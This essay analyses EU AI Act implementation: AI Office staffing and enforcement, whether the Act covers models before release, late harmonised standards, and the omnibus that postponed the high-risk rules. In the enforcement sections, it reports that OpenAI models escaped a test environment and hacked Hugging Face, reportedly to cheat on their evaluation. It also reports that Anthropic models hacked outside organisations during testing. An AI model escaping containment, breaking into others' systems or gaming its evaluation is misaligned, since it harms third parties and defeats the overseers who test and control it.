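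In the same interview, Caroli asked what would happen to companies that did not sign, because she had read conflicting accounts. Sioli answered that they still have to obey the Act and must show in some other way that they do. Signing gives a company no immunity, but the AI Office can use the code "like a checklist" for signatories, while it has to ask other companies more questions. Sioli described a relationship of mutual trust with signatories and insisted that the office would not treat the others in an unfriendly way.

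### How many people enforce the rules

Voss (2024), who had worked on the Act in Parliament, complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the AI Office was too small. In December 2024, before the Office had any enforcement powers, he counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200 people in the two units most concerned with the Act by the end of 2025. He noted that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute already had over 150 staff, though it had no law to enforce.

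The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a web page updated after the omnibus deal of May 2026, gives a total of more than 125 staff. That figure includes people who do not work on enforcement. Sioli told Caroli in 2025 that three or four of the Office's six units worked on innovation policy and research funding. For advanced models, the size of the AI safety unit is more informative. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report from September 2026 that put it at about 40 people. Two months earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, had given 36 for the unit that evaluates models. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from the same week, says the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These numbers may largely describe the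 same people, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The Office has grown, but even its published staff total is well short of the 200 that Voss wanted in two units alone. Uuk reports that Voss renewed his criticism in autumn 2026, saying that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Commission has said, in answer to journalists' questions and not to Voss, that it has what it needs. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following week a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These statements accurately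 describe the Commission's legal powers, but they don't address Voss's complaint about how it uses them. Brando Benifei, for whom Caroli worked during the negotiations, told Soares that the law gives the AI Office enough authority and that the Commission must now give the office political backing, resources and technical expertise.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first serious challenge began before it could use its powers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on their evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

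On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Soares cites Agence Europe's count of more than 30 recipients. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says the trade publication MLex named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. Both signatories of the Code of Practice and Meta, which had refused to sign it, therefore had to answer questions. The Office also pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

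In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke publicly about the requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the AI Office had first looked at documents the two companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

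Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not announced any fine or recall. That pace is reasonable for a new regulator building a case that companies may challenge in court, but slow for a technology whose leading developers release new models every few months. Soares also reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI had signed the code, which includes a commitment to report serious incidents. So the broad support that Caroli rightly considered necessary was not enough to make a signatory comply.

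### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Even with more staff, the AI Office would face a legal problem with these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes from a closed test and hacks another company doesn't fit that definition well.

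The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its provider is still testing. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law, where duties usually depend on placing something on the market. The product-law approach that Caroli defended in 2024 suits a finished hiring program much better than an experimental model that can do damage before anyone sells it.

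The Hugging Face case shows why the answer matters. One of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If a model is already on the EU market, its provider must manage its risks, and the Commission can argue that this duty continues during further tests. But the model with the broadest confirmed role was an "internal-only research model", according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. Recital 97 gives this some support. It excludes a company's own model only if the company uses it solely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. A model that helps to develop the next commercial model arguably fails the first condition. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and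 no court has ruled on the question.

The same uncertainty affects reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future. Incidents involving only unreleased models would be the hardest for the AI Office to discover, because neither customers nor companies building on the models would have seen them.

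Even if the Act applies, the AI Office's toughest measure, a recall, would achieve little against such a model because it was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also simply say it has shut a model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to focus on preventing the next incident and to clarify which safeguards they could demand, including cutting a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem.

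## Late standards and the postponement of the high-risk rules

The Code of Practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk systems such as hiring software, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. By late October 2026, companies could use only one of these. The EU gave late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as its two reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Caroli thought the second mattered more.

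### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards covering the AI Act's legal requirements in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems but do not draft.

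The EU prefers to adopt international standards where they fit. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already covered managing AI within an organisation, but its goals and definitions differ from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write its own.

A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and interested groups can comment. Normally the experts then revise the text and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act's requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

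Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity, under which an authority that doubts a product must prove that it does not comply. An annex to each cited standard shows which of the Act's requirements the standard's clauses cover.

### The missed dates and the first finished standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. According to the European Parliament's research service, in June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too.

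In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the larger working groups gave final comments. A draft that passed the public enquiry would skip the formal vote.

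The drawback of the second change is that if a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry can affect only the next version of the standard. A consumer group might find a serious gap in a test for bias, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish the test unchanged. The small drafting group raises a similar concern, because the other experts see the text only when it is nearly finished. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and they stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

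Openness was still an issue a year later. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard helps providers meet Article 17, which requires procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining their systems. But a company can follow good procedures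 and still build an inaccurate system. The other standards the Commission had requested were still in development on 21 October. Even if CEN and CENELEC publish more of them by the end of December, they could take months longer to gain legal effect, since the Commission took three months to cite the first.

### Which delay mattered more?

When the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, it blamed the late standards and the slow designation of national authorities and of conformity assessment bodies, which certify some products before sale. Caroli objected that the public debate tended to blame only the standards. She argued that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, but that the Act legally requires an enforcement structure in the member states, which was "not yet fully there". She called the states' delays "an even more substantial factor".

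Caroli is right about the standards. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption of conformity as the standards. The Commission had not done so, which makes it partly responsible for the lack of detail.

But the lack of an authority does not suspend a company's duties either. If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026, they would have bound companies even in countries without an authority, though nobody would have inspected those companies. Providers of systems that need outside certification face a more serious legal obstacle, because they cannot complete the required assessment until a state has designated a certifier.

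For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the two delays make each other worse. Under Article 43, providers may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use an outside certifier, and states have been slow to designate these bodies.

Industry replies that complying without standards may be legal but is expensive and uncertain. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of standards under the Act, attributes the difficulty to the high-risk requirements, which are deliberately abstract. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews with companies, found that they broadly support the Act but have trouble getting compliance information, particularly if they build high-risk systems on open-source models. In the final omnibus, the European Union gives both delays as reasons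 for the postponement and says that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly.

### A small firm that sells CV-screening software

Suppose a firm with fifteen employees sells software that screens CVs. The firm may assess its own product without an outside certifier. In its tests, the software shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of equally qualified women. The Act requires the firm to look for bias and take appropriate measures against it, but does not specify how to measure the gap or how large a gap is acceptable.

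A standard could at least settle the method of measurement. If the firm followed a cited standard, an inspector would have to show that its work was inadequate. Without one, the firm has to choose its own method, perhaps with the help of a consultant, and risk an inspector rejecting it later. A large competitor has the same problem but can spread the cost over many more customers.

Without a market surveillance authority, the firm still has to test and document the software, and its customers will probably still ask for proof. But a rejected applicant has no authority to complain to, and nobody can use the Act to take the software off the market.

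Caroli's argument is therefore stronger from the applicant's point of view than from the firm's. Late standards are a more convincing reason than late authorities to give companies more time, because the absence of an inspector doesn't make it harder to comply. EN 18286 may also help this firm less than it would a larger one, because the omnibus lets all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified quality management system, an option the original Act reserved for the very smallest companies.

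Her position in 2025 is also in tension with her 2024 essay, in which she relied on standards to supply the detail missing from the Act's articles. The two positions are legally compatible, and in 2025 she still called standards "really important for a smooth implementation". By May 2026 her emphasis had changed, and she attributed the postponement solely to the unfinished standards, writing that starting the rules without them was widely considered unworkable.

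The delays also weaken her 2024 argument that standards can adapt faster than legislation. The first AI Act standard took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to its citation, while the omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force. Revising an existing standard should be quicker than writing the first one, but nobody has yet tested that for the AI Act.

### Two ways to change the dates

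Article 113 sets the Act's starting dates. The Commission could have proposed a "quick fix" to that article alone, which Caroli thought could pass in as little as a couple of months. Instead, it put the postponement in the AI omnibus, along with contested changes to AI literacy, registration and the use of sensitive personal data.

Her first objection was that the omnibus might not pass by 2 August 2026. In that case, the high-risk rules would start under the old timetable and stop again a few months later. She pointed to another omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties, which the Commission had proposed in February 2025. Parliament took nine months just to adopt its negotiating position on that proposal, while the AI omnibus had little more than eight months for the whole procedure.

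The sustainability package also shows that her alternative was realistic. Legislators had separated the package's most urgent postponements from the rest and passed them in under two months.

Her second objection concerned the dates. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission wanted to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. Once the Commission confirmed that there was enough support, the rules would start six months later for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. If it never did, they would start in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

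Caroli wrote that if she were a company, she would do her best to delay the standards further to reach the latest dates. Industry leads much of the drafting, so companies would have had some opportunity to do this. But other participants could have pushed the work forward, and slow drafting would also have left companies without guidance for longer. She offered no evidence that anyone had deliberately delayed a standard.

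### From the proposal to the final law

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, Parliament's position set fixed dates for the high-risk rules. The final law also set fixed dates and dropped the early start.

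Talks between the institutions failed on 28 April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreement over the regulated products in Annex I. Most governments opposed Parliament's plan to exempt them from the Act. In Caroli's account, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied other governments and the Commission for the exemption, and Germany won the support of France and Italy.

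The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The deal removes only machinery, one of twelve product sectors, from the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write comparable AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Parliament formally adopted the omnibus on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

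Caroli correctly predicted a messy process with "furious lobbying". She had also feared that the law might miss the August deadline. It met the deadline, and she called the process a "qualified success" that the negotiators had concluded "just barely" in time.

The omnibus route may have worked better than Caroli expected in one respect, because the deadline gave both sides a reason to compromise on everything else. But with a quick fix, companies could have known early in 2026 that they had more time. Knowing that probably mattered more to most of them than the other amendments, which Caroli thought did little to reduce their burden.

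The fixed dates also remove the incentive she had criticised, provided companies believe the dates will hold. If the rules start in December 2027 with or without standards, companies have good reason to want the standards early. But legislators have already postponed the rules once because standards were late, and a company that expects another postponement has the same incentive as before.

### The new timetable and the systems it leaves out

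| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
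| Marking AI-generated content: new systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content: systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Caroli had considered the extra time for marking AI-generated content one of the least controversial changes. She said it was a year, but Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives the proposed period as six months. Parliament and the Council shortened it to four months.

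The postponement also affects which systems the high-risk rules cover. Under Article 111, the rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Caroli told Soares in April 2026 that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the postponement gives providers of Annex III systems another 16 months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

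The final law confirms her reading. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. The CV-screening firm could sell its first licence in November 2027 and offer the unchanged program to new customers years later. Most software changes often, so few firms may keep the exemption for long. But the exemption gives firms a reason to leave bias in place, because redesigning the software to reduce it could bring the software under the Act.

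Business groups welcomed the extra time, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026). In IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Kai Zenner called the update positive but its changes "minor steps". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk requirements excessive and argues that the EU has only postponed them. Caroli agrees that the core requirements remain the same, but she had wanted to keep the changes limited.

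How much the extra time helps depends largely on the standards bodies, and the omnibus gives them more work. The Commission must now also request standards or similar documents for companies covered by both the AI Act and another product law. Caroli warned in May that this additional work would need close monitoring.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 would be cited in December 2027, the month the rules for hiring software begin to apply.
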